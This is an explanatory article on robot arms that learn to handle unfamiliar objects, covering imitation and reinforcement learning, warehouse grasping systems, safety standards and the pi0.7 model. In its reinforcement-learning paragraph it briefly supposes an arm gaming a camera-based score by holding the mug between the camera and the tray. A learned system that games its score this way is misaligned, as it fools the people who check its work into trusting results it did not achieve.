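# Robots that learn to handle unfamiliar objects, and what this changes for their deployment

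## How programmed and learned robot arms choose their movements

A robot arm is a chain of rigid links and motor-driven joints with a tool at its end, most often a gripper. Factories have used such arms for decades to weld, paint, load machines and move parts, and most of them repeat movements that an engineer specified in advance for one part in one place. Since the late 2010s, and at a faster pace since 2023, research groups and companies have built arms controlled by a computer model that computes movements from camera images. The model is trained largely on recordings of robots at work, and it can handle objects for which nobody wrote instructions. Some developers continue training the model after the robot has started work, so the robot's behavior may change after it has passed a safety test.

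The simple job of moving a mug from a conveyor belt to a tray shows how the two methods differ.

### The programmed arm

In an older directive, OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, called the usual method "teach-and-repeat". A programmer uses a portable control unit, the teach pendant, to steer the arm from one position to the next by moving it up, down, left or right, or turning it. For the mug, the programmer might enter a point above the belt, a point where the open gripper surrounds the mug, a command to close the gripper, a point above the tray, and a command to open the gripper. The controller stores this list and replays it, usually much faster than the programmer taught it.

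Replay works only if the mug lies where it lay during teaching. Engineers therefore build a fixture, such as a pair of rails and a stop, that brings every mug to rest in the same spot with its handle to the left. If the mugs arrive in varying positions, a camera can be used to locate them. The vision software searches each image for a stored outline of the mug and computes how far the mug has shifted and turned from its reference position. The controller then shifts and turns the taught grasp by the same amount. The programmer also writes responses to foreseeable errors. For example, a gripper that closes all the way is holding nothing, so the program opens it, backs off and tries again. After a second failure, the program stops the belt and switches on a lamp.

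Suppose a glass jug now comes down the belt. If the vision software finds no match, the program runs its error branch and stops, which is the better outcome. If the engineer set the matching threshold too loosely, the software may identify the jug as a mug, and the gripper comes down to a height where the jug is too wide for it. Either way, an engineer has to add a grasp for the jug, a new outline, a new place on the tray and perhaps longer fingers. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the agency's manual for inspectors, says that the movement is predictable as long as the item and the surroundings stay constant, and that any change to either can affect it.

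This work costs the same whether the factory then handles a million jugs or two hundred. The cost hardly matters when spread over a million, but over two hundred it can exceed what the automation saves. Electronics plants that assemble many products in small batches face it at every changeover. *LIBERO-Industry* (Sung, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports that frequent changes tend to require reprogramming, recalibrating and re-teaching conventional automation, and sometimes changing the work cell itself. The problem is worse in a warehouse whose stock changes every week, and in a home nobody can list all the items in advance. Researchers at the University of Michigan add that clothes, ropes and fabrics change shape as a robot handles them, so they have no fixed shape for a stored outline to match.

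### The learned arm

The learned arm uses a policy instead of stored positions. A policy is a function, learned from data, that turns what the robot senses, and any instruction, into its next movements. Here the inputs are images from a camera on the wrist and another above the belt, the current joint angles, and perhaps the sentence "put the mug on the tray". The policy uses these to compute a short series of movements, often about a second's worth. The arm carries out all or part of the series, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats until the mug is on the tray.

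This system has no outline, taught grasp or error branch. If the mug tips over, the policy receives images of a mug on its side and outputs the movements its training has linked to similar images. It responds to the jug in the same way. Unless its developers add a separate check, a policy has no equivalent of "no match found", so the arm moves even when the object is unfamiliar. This is the source of both the benefit and much of the risk. The arm may grasp the jug neatly by the handle, because the training data contained other objects with handles, or it may repeat the mug grasp a few centimetres too low.

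Most such policies come from imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations, or recorded examples of the task. Demonstrations are usually made by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot directly while a computer stores each image with the action the person took. The simplest version of imitation learning, behavioural cloning, trains the policy π to predict those actions. It maximises the sum of log π(*a* | *o*) over all recorded pairs of observation *o* and action *a*, where π(*a* | *o*) is the probability the policy assigns to *a* given *o*. This sum measures how well the policy predicts the person's actions and doesn't include task success. The policy therefore succeeds only so far as copying those actions also gets the mug onto the tray.

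Reinforcement learning instead trains a policy by trial and error. The robot attempts the task and receives a score for the outcome, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This can produce movements better than any in the demonstrations, but the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) identifies two persistent difficulties. Trial and error on a real machine can be costly or unsafe, and it is hard to define a score without loopholes. For example, if a camera scored the mug job by checking whether the mug appears inside the tray's outline, an arm could score well by holding the mug between the camera and the tray.

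Many recent systems are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers take a model trained on images and text from the web and train it further on robot data, so that it turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Google DeepMind introduced this type of model in 2023 with RT-2. The web data teaches the model what the word "jug" refers to, which it may not be able to learn from the robot data alone. Training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of data is called fine-tuning, and a factory that wants a VLA for one job will normally start by fine-tuning an existing one.

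### What counts as unfamiliar

Generalisation means success on objects, places, instructions or tasks that were not in the training data. A situation is "out of distribution" when it differs from the training data in a way that affects the policy. An attempt is "zero-shot" when the training data contained no example of that particular object or task. These terms cover very unequal achievements, so it helps to distinguish between those achievements.

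| Kind of unfamiliarity | In the mug job | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| New example of a known type | A taller blue mug, after demonstrations with white ones | The image, and the grasp a little |
| New type of object | A jug | The image, the noun in the instruction, the grasp |
| New physical behaviour | A full mug, a greasy one, a soft silicone one | The force and speed required, sometimes with no visible sign |
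| New task | Emptying the mug instead of moving it | The instruction and the whole movement |
| New room | Another belt height, other lighting, clutter | The image, and the path if something stands in the way |
| New robot body | A longer arm or a different hand | The motor commands behind every movement |

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) gives a more formal version. It calls a change visual if it alters the images, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would now have to move differently. A change can be more than one of these (the jug is all three), and the taxonomy divides the combinations into 22 finer axes. A blue mug of the same shape is only a visual change. A full mug with a lid on may be only a behavioural change, since the extra weight doesn't show in any image and can't be detected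 until the arm lifts the mug.

The distinction matters in practice because recognising an object and moving correctly around it are separate abilities. In trials on real robots, Gao and colleagues found that open-source VLAs performed better under changes of appearance, except camera angle, than under changes that required new movement. Adapting to a new robot body is harder still, and the survey *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025) concluded that policies did not yet transfer between robots with different numbers of joints. A company that advertises a robot for "unseen objects" may therefore mean anything from a new colour to a new material. The scheme also doesn't cover several of these changes happening at once, as they do in ordinary kitchens, and Gao and colleagues mostly varied one thing at a time.

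### Why small errors accumulate

A job that looks like one action to a person consists of many small movements. If a job has 50 independent steps that each succeed 99% of the time, and a single failure spoils the job, the whole job succeeds about 60% of the time (0.99^50). For the job to succeed 95% of the time, each step must succeed about 99.9% of the time.

In that calculation, one failed step ends the job. An arm that could detect each failed step and repeat it once, with the same odds, would fail at one step in 10,000 and complete the job 99.5% of the time. Recovering from failures therefore helps far more than a slightly better grasp. But imitation learning provides few examples of recovery, because skilled demonstrators seldom make the mistakes a policy would need to recover from.

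Suppose the gripper came down centred over the mug in every demonstration, but the policy brings it down a centimetre to the left. The wrist camera now shows a view that appears in no demonstration, so the next action is less reliable and leads to a view even less like the demonstrations. The review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) lists this problem, covariate shift, among the main limitations of imitation learning. As a rough model of the effect, suppose the policy has a 1% chance of error at each step while its images resemble the training data, and every action from the first error onwards is wrong. It will then produce about 11 wrong actions on average over 50 steps, and about 37 over 100 steps. If it returned to situations like those in its training data after each error, it would average half a wrong action over 50 steps.

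Developers have two main defences. One is to have the policy predict a series of actions, an "action chunk", from each set of images, and carry out several of them before taking new images. An error then does not feed straight into the next action. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) shows theoretically that this feedback can make errors grow exponentially and that chunks can limit the growth. However, the arm is briefly acting on old images, so if the mug rolls, the gripper closes where the mug was.

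Chunks are used almost universally, but why they help so much is not fully settled. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 90 simulated tasks, with 50 human demonstrations per task. The demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from images taken ten steps earlier, rather than from current ones. A policy that chose one action at a time from these older images did at least as well as one that executed chunks. This result does not fit the usual explanation, that chunks preserve the smooth sequences of human movement. Lazzati and colleagues instead credit the delay between image and action, along with the way a policy trained on chunks learns to predict each action from many different delays, which makes it behave like a group of models with partly independent errors.

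The other defence is to include recoveries in the training data. A team at Siemens did this in a factory in Erlangen, Germany, where a robot had to pick a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and push it into a gap in a cardboard package. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) report that they fine-tuned π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, on 2,535 demonstrations, about ten hours of work. Of these, 242 began from failures such as a missed grasp or two bags in the gripper. Early errors still led to later ones. For example, when the gripper took a bag at a poor angle, the insertion several steps later failed too. The team had steered the robot into the failures by hand to record the recoveries, and they acknowledge that these staged failures may differ from those the policy encounters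 on its own.

### Where programming is still better

The final success rates at Erlangen "did not meet expectations". The Siemens engineers also still relied on much of the old method in the new one. They held the box and the bin in place with fixtures and installed light panels so that the images would vary less. They dropped a useful movement, shaking the bag to settle its contents, partly because the policy had no memory and could not reproduce a repeated motion well.

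The simulated tests by Sung and colleagues are closer to the mug example. An arm has to move parts between a belt and a fixed or moving destination, which ranges from a broad tray to an inlay that fits the part exactly. Parts spaced a distance *d* apart on a belt of speed *V* arrive every *d*/*V* seconds, so a spacing of 30 centimetres at 10 centimetres per second leaves three seconds for each. Sung and colleagues ran five published policies 360 times each on 36 such tasks. No policy completed any of the tasks, and the best transferred 0.4% of the parts. The developers had fine-tuned all five on household tasks in a related simulator and on no conveyor work, so the tests measure how far skill carried over to an unfamiliar setting. That makes the results weaker evidence against learned arms, since a policy trained for the belt might do much better.

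For a known part at a known belt speed, however, a programmed arm does this work routinely. The survey *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) stresses that industrial robots are valued for precision, repeatability and throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. A replayed path does well on all three. It is also easier to check, because an engineer can read every branch of the program, run a cycle, and expect the next one to follow the same path to within a small tolerance. Where the parts do not vary, there is little reason to accept the uncertainty of a learned policy, whose reliability the engineer has to estimate from trials. Trials are a slow way to learn about rare failures. For example, 300 attempts without a failure only support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%, and only for objects and conditions like those in the trials.

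### Safeguards, and which of them need a known path

In a traditional robot cell, a fence keeps people away from the arm, and an interlock stops the arm when someone opens the gate. Light curtains and laser scanners can also stop the arm when someone approaches, without a physical barrier. A programmer working inside the fence must hold an enabling switch for the arm to move, and the arm moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second. OSHA cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened outside normal operation, during installation, testing, programming or maintenance, when people were within the arm's reach.

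Other cells let people and robots share the space. With speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how close a person is, and the arm slows down and then stops before contact. Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps it too weak to injure. OSHA wants the force and pressure of each expected contact measured before the buyer accepts such a cell, and compared with limits for that part of the body. This is done separately for a free hand that the arm bumps and a hand that it traps against a fixture. OSHA's guidance follows the 2012 US edition of the robot safety standard. The 2025 international revision builds the requirements for shared spaces into the main standard (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025).

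Fences, interlocks, enabling switches, mechanical stops and monitored speed limits work whatever path the arm takes, so they protect people from a learned arm about as well as from a programmed one. A barrier may be inadequate if the gripper releases an object at speed, because one that stops a mug may not stop something heavier. Separation monitoring also mostly works for learned arms, if the engineer calculates the stopping distance for the fastest movement and heaviest load that the controller allows, and accepts a slower or larger cell.

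The contact measurements depend on a list of places where the arm could strike or trap someone. They also depend on knowing the object in the gripper, because OSHA counts the workpiece as part of what makes contact. At the same force, the edge of a knife injures a hand more than the rounded side of a mug. An arm that picks up whatever is in front of it has no complete list of contacts to measure. Risk assessment is similarly difficult. OSHA asks for separate assessments even for two identical machines in one plant, because their paths, poses and grippers may differ, and a learned arm may take a different path on every attempt. Its movements are also harder for people beside it to anticipate than those of a programmed arm, whose cycle workers have watched thousands of times.

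A household robot has no fence around it, and the standard for robot cells, ISO (2025), excludes consumer products and service robots to which the public has access. Of the protections above, mainly the limits on speed, force and weight remain in a home. A robot slow and weak enough to be harmless on any path cannot lift very much.

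## Warehouse robots that grasp products they have never seen

Picking up unfamiliar objects is the most mature skill of robot arms that use machine learning. It is also one of the narrowest, because the arm stays in one place and repeats one action while the objects change. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon warehouse with more than a million different products. New ones arrive constantly, and the software often has no advance information about their shape, colour or softness.

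Robots did this work slowly in 2016, when Amazon held a contest for machines that moved mixed products in and out of shelves. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) reports that the winner handled about 100 items an hour, compared with 400 for a person, and describes handling diverse objects in cluttered spaces as an open problem. Over the next two years, two research projects showed how a robot arm could use large amounts of data to learn to grasp.

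### Dex-Net: scoring grasps with simulated images

Mahler, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Dex-Net 2.0*, trained a neural network entirely on computer-generated data to estimate whether a grasp will hold. They scaled each of 1,500 three-dimensional object models to fit a gripper that opens five centimetres. For each model, a program selected up to 100 grasps, each defined by two points on opposite sides of the object where the fingers could press towards each other. A physics calculation then rated how well each grasp would resist pushes and twists, allowing for small errors in position and friction. About 21% of the training examples counted as good grasps.

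The program also rendered each object as a depth image, in which every pixel records distance instead of colour, and added noise like that of a real camera. This produced 6.7 million small images, each centred on one grasp and labelled good or bad. The trained network then guides a real arm in four steps:

1. A depth camera takes an image of the object on the table.
2. The software finds several hundred candidate grasps between opposing edges.
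3. For each candidate *u* in image *y*, the network computes a score *Q*(*u*, *y*), its estimate of the probability that the grasp will hold.
4. The arm carries out the highest-scoring grasp that it can reach without hitting the table.

The network finds places on a surface where two fingers might fit, and none of these steps identifies the object as, say, a mug or a jug.

A grasp counted as successful if the arm could lift the object, carry it and keep hold of it while shaking it. On eight known objects with deliberately awkward shapes, a version with extra training on those objects succeeded in 93% of 80 trials. On ten household objects that were not in the training data, the general version succeeded in 80% of 50 trials. Mahler and colleagues also tested an older method, which matches the image to a library of known models and looks up a stored grasp. Its success rate fell from 95% on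 the known objects to 52% on the new ones.

With a more thorough search for candidate grasps, the network succeeded in 94% of 100 trials on 40 household objects, some of them hinged or soft. The network also estimates each grasp's chance of success, so a robot can decline an object when the estimate is low, which an ordinary policy doesn't allow. It gave 69 of the 100 grasps a better than even chance, and 68 of those held. Refusing the other 31 would have avoided five of the six failures but given up 26 grasps that worked.

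### QT-Opt: learning from real attempts

Dex-Net chooses a grasp once and then carries it out. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) instead used reinforcement learning to train an arm to keep adjusting as it moved. Seven arms at Google practised on bins that held four to ten objects each, from a collection of about 1,000. They made 580,000 attempts in about 800 robot hours over four months. People changed the objects every four hours during the working day and left the arms running at night. The first attempts came from a simple script with random variations, which succeeded 15 to 30% of the time. The team switched to the learned policy once it succeeded in 50% of attempts.

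An attempt scored 1 if it ended with the arm holding an object above a certain height and 0 otherwise, with a small deduction for each step. The arm then dropped the object, and software checked the camera image for the resulting change.

The network learned a function *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total score to expect if the arm makes movement *a* in situation *s* and then the best available movements. In simplified form, training pulls *Q*(*s*, *a*) towards *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *r* is the immediate score, *s*′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the next movements *a*′, and γ makes later scores count for less. A successful lift therefore raises the value of closing the gripper just before it, and then the value of the approach before that. To choose a movement, the software scores 64 random ones, draws 64 more that resemble the best six, and selects from those. It does this up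 to 20 times per attempt, with a new image each time.

The arm earned points only for the final result, so it learned to make movements that prepared for a grasp. Without anyone programming or demonstrating these behaviors, it knocked over a ketchup bottle to get a better hold, pushed blocks apart, followed a rolling ball and gripped again when an object slipped.

The arms succeeded in 96% of attempts on objects that were not in the training data, with 102 attempts by each of the seven robots. A version trained only on the stored attempts reached 87%. Training on 28,000 further attempts, made with the current policy, raised this to 96%, an early example of a robot improving from its own work.

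In that test, each arm could pick any object in the bin, and every object was then put back. Kalashnikov and colleagues also ran a test five times in which one arm had 30 attempts to empty a bin of 28 objects. Its success rate was 88% over the first 20 attempts but 76% over all 30, and it emptied the bin in two of the five runs. The last objects were mostly small ones stuck in corners. An arm's success rate therefore depends partly on whether it can leave difficult objects until later, which it cannot do when it has to pick the specific items in a customer's order.

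### Amazon's arms

Amazon now has more than a million robots, but most of them carry shelves or packages. It has only thousands of arms that grasp things, according to *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Amazon expects the number of arms to more than double in 2026. In October 2025 the company presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several arms, but by February 2026 it had stopped using it in its warehouses, according to an update to Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (2025).

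The Robin arms, which lift packages from jumbled piles with suction cups, use an approach close to Dex-Net's. A model scores the possible grasps and the arm tries the most promising, but the model was trained on more than 394,000 real picks, as Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023) report in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*. Amazon compared the learned ranking with its best hand-written rule over about 1.16 million picks each. According to 虎嗅网, the learned ranking succeeded in 93.73% of picks and the rule in 92.28%, which means the learned ranking had nearly a fifth fewer failures.

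Vulcan, a newer system, handles individual products instead of packages. Amazon has run it in Spokane, Washington, and in Hamburg since 2025, and plans wider use in 2027, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). Vulcan has force sensors because it has to touch its surroundings as it works. Aaron Parness, a director of applied science at Amazon, says that when industrial robots touch something unexpectedly, they usually either stop or smash through it.

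The products Vulcan handles sit in pods, tall fabric shelving units that small mobile robots carry around the building. Each pod has dozens of bins with elastic bands across the front. Vulcan arms stow new stock in the bins and pick products out for orders.

Hudson and colleagues describe a stowing process in which a person takes each item out of a crate, checks it for damage, sets aside anything unsuitable for the robot, such as liquids, and puts the rest on a conveyor. One person can supply three robots. The items wait in a wall of 32 slots beside each arm. When a pod arrives, neural networks estimate the outline and depth of the products behind its elastic bands. The software then chooses an item, a bin and one of several prepared movements. A separate machine pulls the bands aside, and the arm can use a thin aluminium plank to push the bin's contents together. Small conveyor belts on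 the gripper's jaws feed the new item into the gap.

Neural networks interpret the images, but engineers wrote the movements and most of the planning. They also avoided the hard part of grasping by having a person take each item out of the mixed crate and a conveyor feed it straight between the robot's jaws. The remaining difficulty is fitting the item into a crowded bin.

The system has made more than 500,000 stows in a working warehouse, and people checked the outcomes of the latest 100,000 attempts:

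- 85.9% succeeded.
- 9.3% failed harmlessly, with the item still in the gripper.
- 4.8% caused a defect. Most of these were items that fell on the floor (3.8%), and 0.2% of attempts damaged something.

Stowing attempts succeeded 90.7% of the time when the bin already had enough free space, and 66.7% of the time when the arm first had to push the contents aside. In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. Hudson and colleagues designed the system to handle 80% of the warehouse's items. ENTER.CO's *Amazon crea robot con sentido del tacto* gives a similar figure for Vulcan, about 75%.

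Picking gives a robot less choice than stowing. A stowing robot can match any of 32 items with any of up to 52 bins, whereas a picking robot must retrieve the specific product ordered, which may be behind others. 虎嗅网 relays the Vulcan picking team's results from an early trial. Between January and March 2025, the robots received 6,561 requests that software had already screened for suitability. They attempted 5,157 and completed 4,690, which is 90.9% of the attempts but only 71.5% of the requests.

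Three quarters of the shortfall arose before the arm tried to grasp anything. Sometimes the robot could not handle the elastic bands, and sometimes the software could not confidently identify the product or find a reliable spot for the suction cup. About 19.4% of all requests went to people for such reasons. A mobile robot then has to take the whole pod to a human workstation, and the picking team warns that these extra trips can add to congestion. An Amazon representative told Fortune (2025) that Vulcan would be able to pick up hundreds of millions of different objects, but that figure describes the variety of the stock and doesn't measure how often picks succeed.

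### Why these success rates are good enough

A robot arm that fails one attempt in seven would be useless in many jobs, but it can still be used to stow products in bins, partly because most products survive a failed attempt. If the item is still in the gripper, the robot can try again, perhaps with a roomier bin.

The robot can also leave items to people, who work in the same building and already know the job. Parness told CNBC, according to RetailWire, that Vulcan would never have happened if it had to do every stow and pick. The standard for a good grip is also lower than it would be for a robot that serves coffee. Dex-Net and QT-Opt only had to lift an object and hold it, so gripping a mug by its rim counted as much as gripping it by its handle.

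The person who feeds the stowing robots stands at the far end of a conveyor, so nobody comes within reach of the arm during normal operation. Failures may change that, because a person has to deal with the items the robots drop or damage. At the rates above, each robot drops about ten items an hour and damages one about every hour and a half. If the person has to enter the robot's workspace to deal with them, this is the kind of work outside normal operation in which OSHA found many accidents.

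A short calculation shows how retries and refusals affect the number of items stowed. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *f* the chance of a harmless failure and *d* the chance of a defect, so that *p* + *f* + *d* = 1. If these chances stay the same on every attempt, the chance of success within two attempts is *p* + *fp*. With unlimited attempts, it approaches *p*/(*p* + *d*). The table applies the stowing results to 100 items, assuming that the robot accepts 80 of them, as designed, and that people handle whatever remains unstowed.

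| Attempts allowed | Stowed by the robot | Defects | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 68.7 | 3.9 | 27.4 |
| Two | 75.1 | 4.2 | 20.7 |

The second attempt succeeds for most of the items that failed harmlessly the first time. It cannot undo a dropped or damaged item, and it adds a few defects because the robot can drop an item on any attempt. Even with unlimited retries, the robot would correctly stow only 94.7% of the items it accepts. If all its failures were harmless, two attempts would be enough to stow 98%. This is why Hudson and colleagues prioritize reducing defects over reducing harmless failures. The calculation is probably somewhat optimistic, since an item that failed once because of its shape may well fail again.

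Failures also slow the robot down. Attempts in the study took an average of 12.1 seconds, or 14.1 seconds per successful stow. Changing pods adds about 0.75 seconds per item, which gives a calculated rate of about 240 items an hour. The measured rate was 224, and other delays, such as pods that leave without receiving anything, probably explain part of the difference. If every attempt succeeded, the same calculation would give 298 items an hour, just under the designers' target of 300.

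The extra work a refusal causes depends on when it happens. The person at the conveyor already has the item in hand, so holding it back takes little effort. A picking request that fails at the robot's workstation can require another pod journey. If every uncompleted request in the Vulcan trial had needed one, there would have been 285 extra journeys per 1,000 requests. The picking team therefore wants to screen out unsuitable requests before the pod sets off.

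### A humanoid in unfamiliar rooms

Outside a warehouse, a robot may first have to find its way through an unprepared room to the object. In *FetchMan*, Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, using a policy they trained entirely in simulation.

A script produced 150,000 demonstrations of a simulated robot walking to a bowl and picking it up, nearly all in different indoor scenes. A policy trained to imitate 5,000 of these succeeded 40% of the time in new simulated scenes. Training on 50,000 raised the success rate to 67%, but using all 150,000 raised it no further. Rayyan and colleagues attribute this limit to the demonstrator. The script used the bowl's exact position and went through fixed stages of reaching, descending, closing and lifting. The policy had only camera images and measurements of the robot's body, so it had to infer when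 one stage ended and the next began. It often tried to grasp the bowl from too far away.

Reinforcement learning corrected much of this, raising success in simulation to 83%. The simulator ran eight attempts from each starting position and scored each attempt 1 or 0. The method needed a reasonably good policy to start from, and when the team applied it to the 40% version, success peaked at 42%.

The final policy succeeded in 22 of 30 trials (73.3%) on the real robot in rooms it had never been in. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be between about 56% and 86%. The policy without reinforcement learning succeeded in 17 of 30, so the real-world difference could be due to chance, though the larger simulated test supports a real improvement. Walking does not seem to have been the main problem, because the robot still failed in 5 of 22 trials when it started within reach of the bowl.

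FetchMan was tested in unfamiliar rooms with a familiar kind of object, almost the reverse of the warehouse test. Rayyan and colleagues also trained a version on many kinds of object, using 350,000 demonstrations and the object's name as an instruction. It succeeded in 62% of simulated trials. They tried it only informally on the real robot, where it could fetch several kinds of object but was noticeably less reliable than the version trained on bowls.

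## π0.7: operating kitchen appliances without demonstrations of the task

The warehouse arms and the humanoid in FetchMan handle unfamiliar objects or work in unfamiliar rooms, but each performs an action its developers trained it to do. In April 2026 Physical Intelligence, whose π0.5 model the Siemens team fine-tuned, presented π0.7, which also attempts tasks for which the company collected no demonstrations.

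π0.7's design goes back to RT-2, the first VLA, which Google announced in July 2023. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, reports that people steered 13 robots over 17 months to record more than 130,000 tasks for its training. For each new camera image, RT-2 produced a string of numbers that gave the gripper's next position, angle and opening. The recordings included plenty of picking up and putting down, and RT-2 could move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift even though she appeared nowhere in the robot data. Karol Hausman, a member of the RT-2 team, later founded Physical Intelligence with four other roboticists from Google. The company presented its first model, π0, in October 2024 and π0.5 in April 2025. π0.5 could clean up a kitchen or bedroom that it had never been in.

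### From images and a prompt to movements

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA with about five billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Four billion are in its backbone, which started as Gemma 3, an open Google model that could already interpret images and text. The other 860 million are in the action expert, a smaller network that uses the backbone's internal results to compute movements. The backbone receives images from up to four cameras, along with frames from the previous few seconds, so the model has the short memory that the policy at Erlangen lacked.

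The model computes a series of 50 movements at a time, which lasts one second on most of the company's robots and 2.5 seconds on the UR5e, a heavier industrial arm that receives fewer commands per second. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of these movements before it switches to a new series. Computing a series takes 38 to 127 milliseconds on a data-centre processor, and the arm keeps moving in the meantime. Ai and colleagues therefore simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training, so that each new series continues smoothly from the movements already under way.

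The action expert uses flow matching, a method that also works for generating images. It starts with random numbers in place of the 50 movements and shifts them, in five steps, until they form a usable series. To train it in the method's usual form, a computer takes a recorded series *a* and a random series ε and blends them:

*a*_τ = τ*a* + (1 − τ)ε, with τ between 0 (all noise) and 1 (the recording).

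The network *v* receives this blend, the value of τ, the observations *o* and the prompt *C*. It has to output the direction that leads from the noise to the recording, and training minimises its average squared error:

E ‖*v*(*a*_τ, τ, *o*, *C*) − (*a* − ε)‖².

When the robot is operating, the software has no recording, so it starts from pure noise and adds one fifth of *v* five times, recomputing *v* before each addition.

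Flow matching helps when people do the same job in different ways. Suppose demonstrators reached around a mug from the left (−1) half the time and from the right (+1) the other half. A model trained only to minimise the squared error of its movements would choose the average, 0, and drive the gripper into the mug. With flow matching, if the network has learned *v* perfectly, a random start at 0.30 moves through 0.24, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.43 to 1.00. A start at −0.30 ends at −1, so the arm goes around one side or the other.

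### What the prompt contains

The company's earlier models received only a short description of the task. A prompt for π0.7 can contain much more, and its parts come from different sources during training than during use.

| Part of the prompt | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask, such as "pick up the peeler" | A description of that stretch of the recording | Text from a person or from a separate "high-level policy" |
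| Speed | The length of the recording, to the nearest 500 steps | A length that only 15% of recordings of the task beat |
| Quality | A person's score from 1 to 5 | Always 5 |
| Mistake | A person's note of whether the robot made an error in that stretch | Always "false" |
| Goal images | Real images from later in the recording, and generated ones | Images from a separate image model |

The goal images show how the scene should look from the robot's cameras a few seconds later. The instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grip the handle, but an image can show the gripper already around it. An image model with 14 billion parameters generates the goal images from the current camera images and the text of the subtask. It builds on a model trained on web data, with further training on robot recordings, videos of people at work, and general image and video collections. It can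 therefore draw on examples of far more appliances than the company's robots have handled. Generating a set of images takes 1.25 seconds on four processors, and the software requests a new set whenever the subtask changes or four seconds have passed.

A goal image makes the problem easier for π0.7, because the model only needs to work out which movements lead from the current picture to the desired one. Ai and colleagues included goal images in only a quarter of the training examples and randomly left out other parts of the prompt, so the trained model also works with incomplete prompts.

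### Why failed attempts are useful in training

Developers often discard clumsy recordings, because behavioural cloning copies whatever it receives. Suppose a third of the laundry recordings show quick, neat folds and the rest show slow or botched ones, all starting from similar situations. A policy without labels learns the mixture

π(*a* | *o*) = ⅓ π(*a* | *o*, good) + ⅔ π(*a* | *o*, poor),

so about two thirds of its behaviour resembles the poor recordings. If the prompt includes the quality score, the policy learns the good and the poor behaviour as responses to different prompts. Setting the score to 5 then requests the good behaviour.

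The poor recordings are still useful, because one network learns from all of them. They include mistakes, such as dropping a shirt from the gripper, and sometimes the recovery. Earlier models made many of these mistakes while controlling a robot on their own, so the recordings should be closer to a policy's real errors than the failures the Siemens team staged by hand.

Ai and colleagues tested the labels on folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked the human recordings by speed and fold quality, then trained new models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% and on all of them, once with labels and once without. The models trained with labels kept improving as data was added, even though the average quality of the data fell, whereas more data could make a model trained without labels worse.

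In another comparison, using coffee, box and laundry tasks, the team removed either the labels or all recordings of robots working on their own. Both changes reduced performance on every task, and throughput fell most. The removed recordings included reinforcement learning runs by π\*0.6, an earlier model, so part of π0.7's skill comes from copying what another model had learned by trial and error. The complete π0.7 roughly matched the specialised versions of π\*0.6 on these tasks and had higher throughput in building boxes and folding the more difficult laundry. All of these tasks were in its training data.

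The software can also strengthen the effect of the labels. It computes the direction *v* with and without the speed and quality labels, multiplies the difference by a factor between 1.3 and 2.2, and adds it to the labelled result. This pushes the movements further towards those that distinguish fast, clean recordings from the rest.

### The air fryer

In Physical Intelligence's best-known test, a mobile robot with two arms had to "load a sweet potato into the air fryer". The task has four scored steps: opening the appliance, picking up the potato, placing it in the basket and closing the appliance. According to the company's online announcement, *π0.7* (2026), the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task.

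A person then coached it step by step with spoken instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". Each instruction replaced the subtask text that the high-level policy would otherwise have supplied. The robot performed much better with coaching, although nobody had changed its parameters or steered its arms. Ai and colleagues obtained similar results with two other kitchen tasks, emptying an air fryer onto a plate and toasting half a bagel in a toaster oven. π0.5 and π0.6 did very poorly with similar coaching because they did not follow the instructions well enough.

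Coaching still requires a person to stand by for a job that can take five minutes. After several coached runs, the developers used the recorded instructions to fine-tune the high-level policy, which takes the camera images, the overall task and the instructions given so far, and outputs the next instruction. With this policy in place of the coach, the robot roughly matched its coached performance on five tasks.

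This training taught the system which instruction to give next but taught π0.7 no new movements, so coaching can only combine movements that some instruction already produces. If no instruction got the robot to open an appliance's latch, someone would presumably still have to demonstrate how to open it. π0.7 needed no coach for shorter jobs. It pressed the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a cooker, wiped headphones and spun a desk fan, although the company had collected no robot data for any of these tasks.

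Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) gives air fryer success rates of 5% without instructions and 95% with human guidance, but neither figure is in the paper. Clubic's *Cette IA permettrait aux robots d'exécuter des tâches qu’ils n’ont jamais apprises* describes an improvement from rewording the instructions beforehand, without changing the model, which is different from having a person help during the task. If wording matters as much as the researchers quoted in these articles suggest, a success rate applies only to the model with the instructions its testers used, and a customer who phrases a request differently may get a different result.

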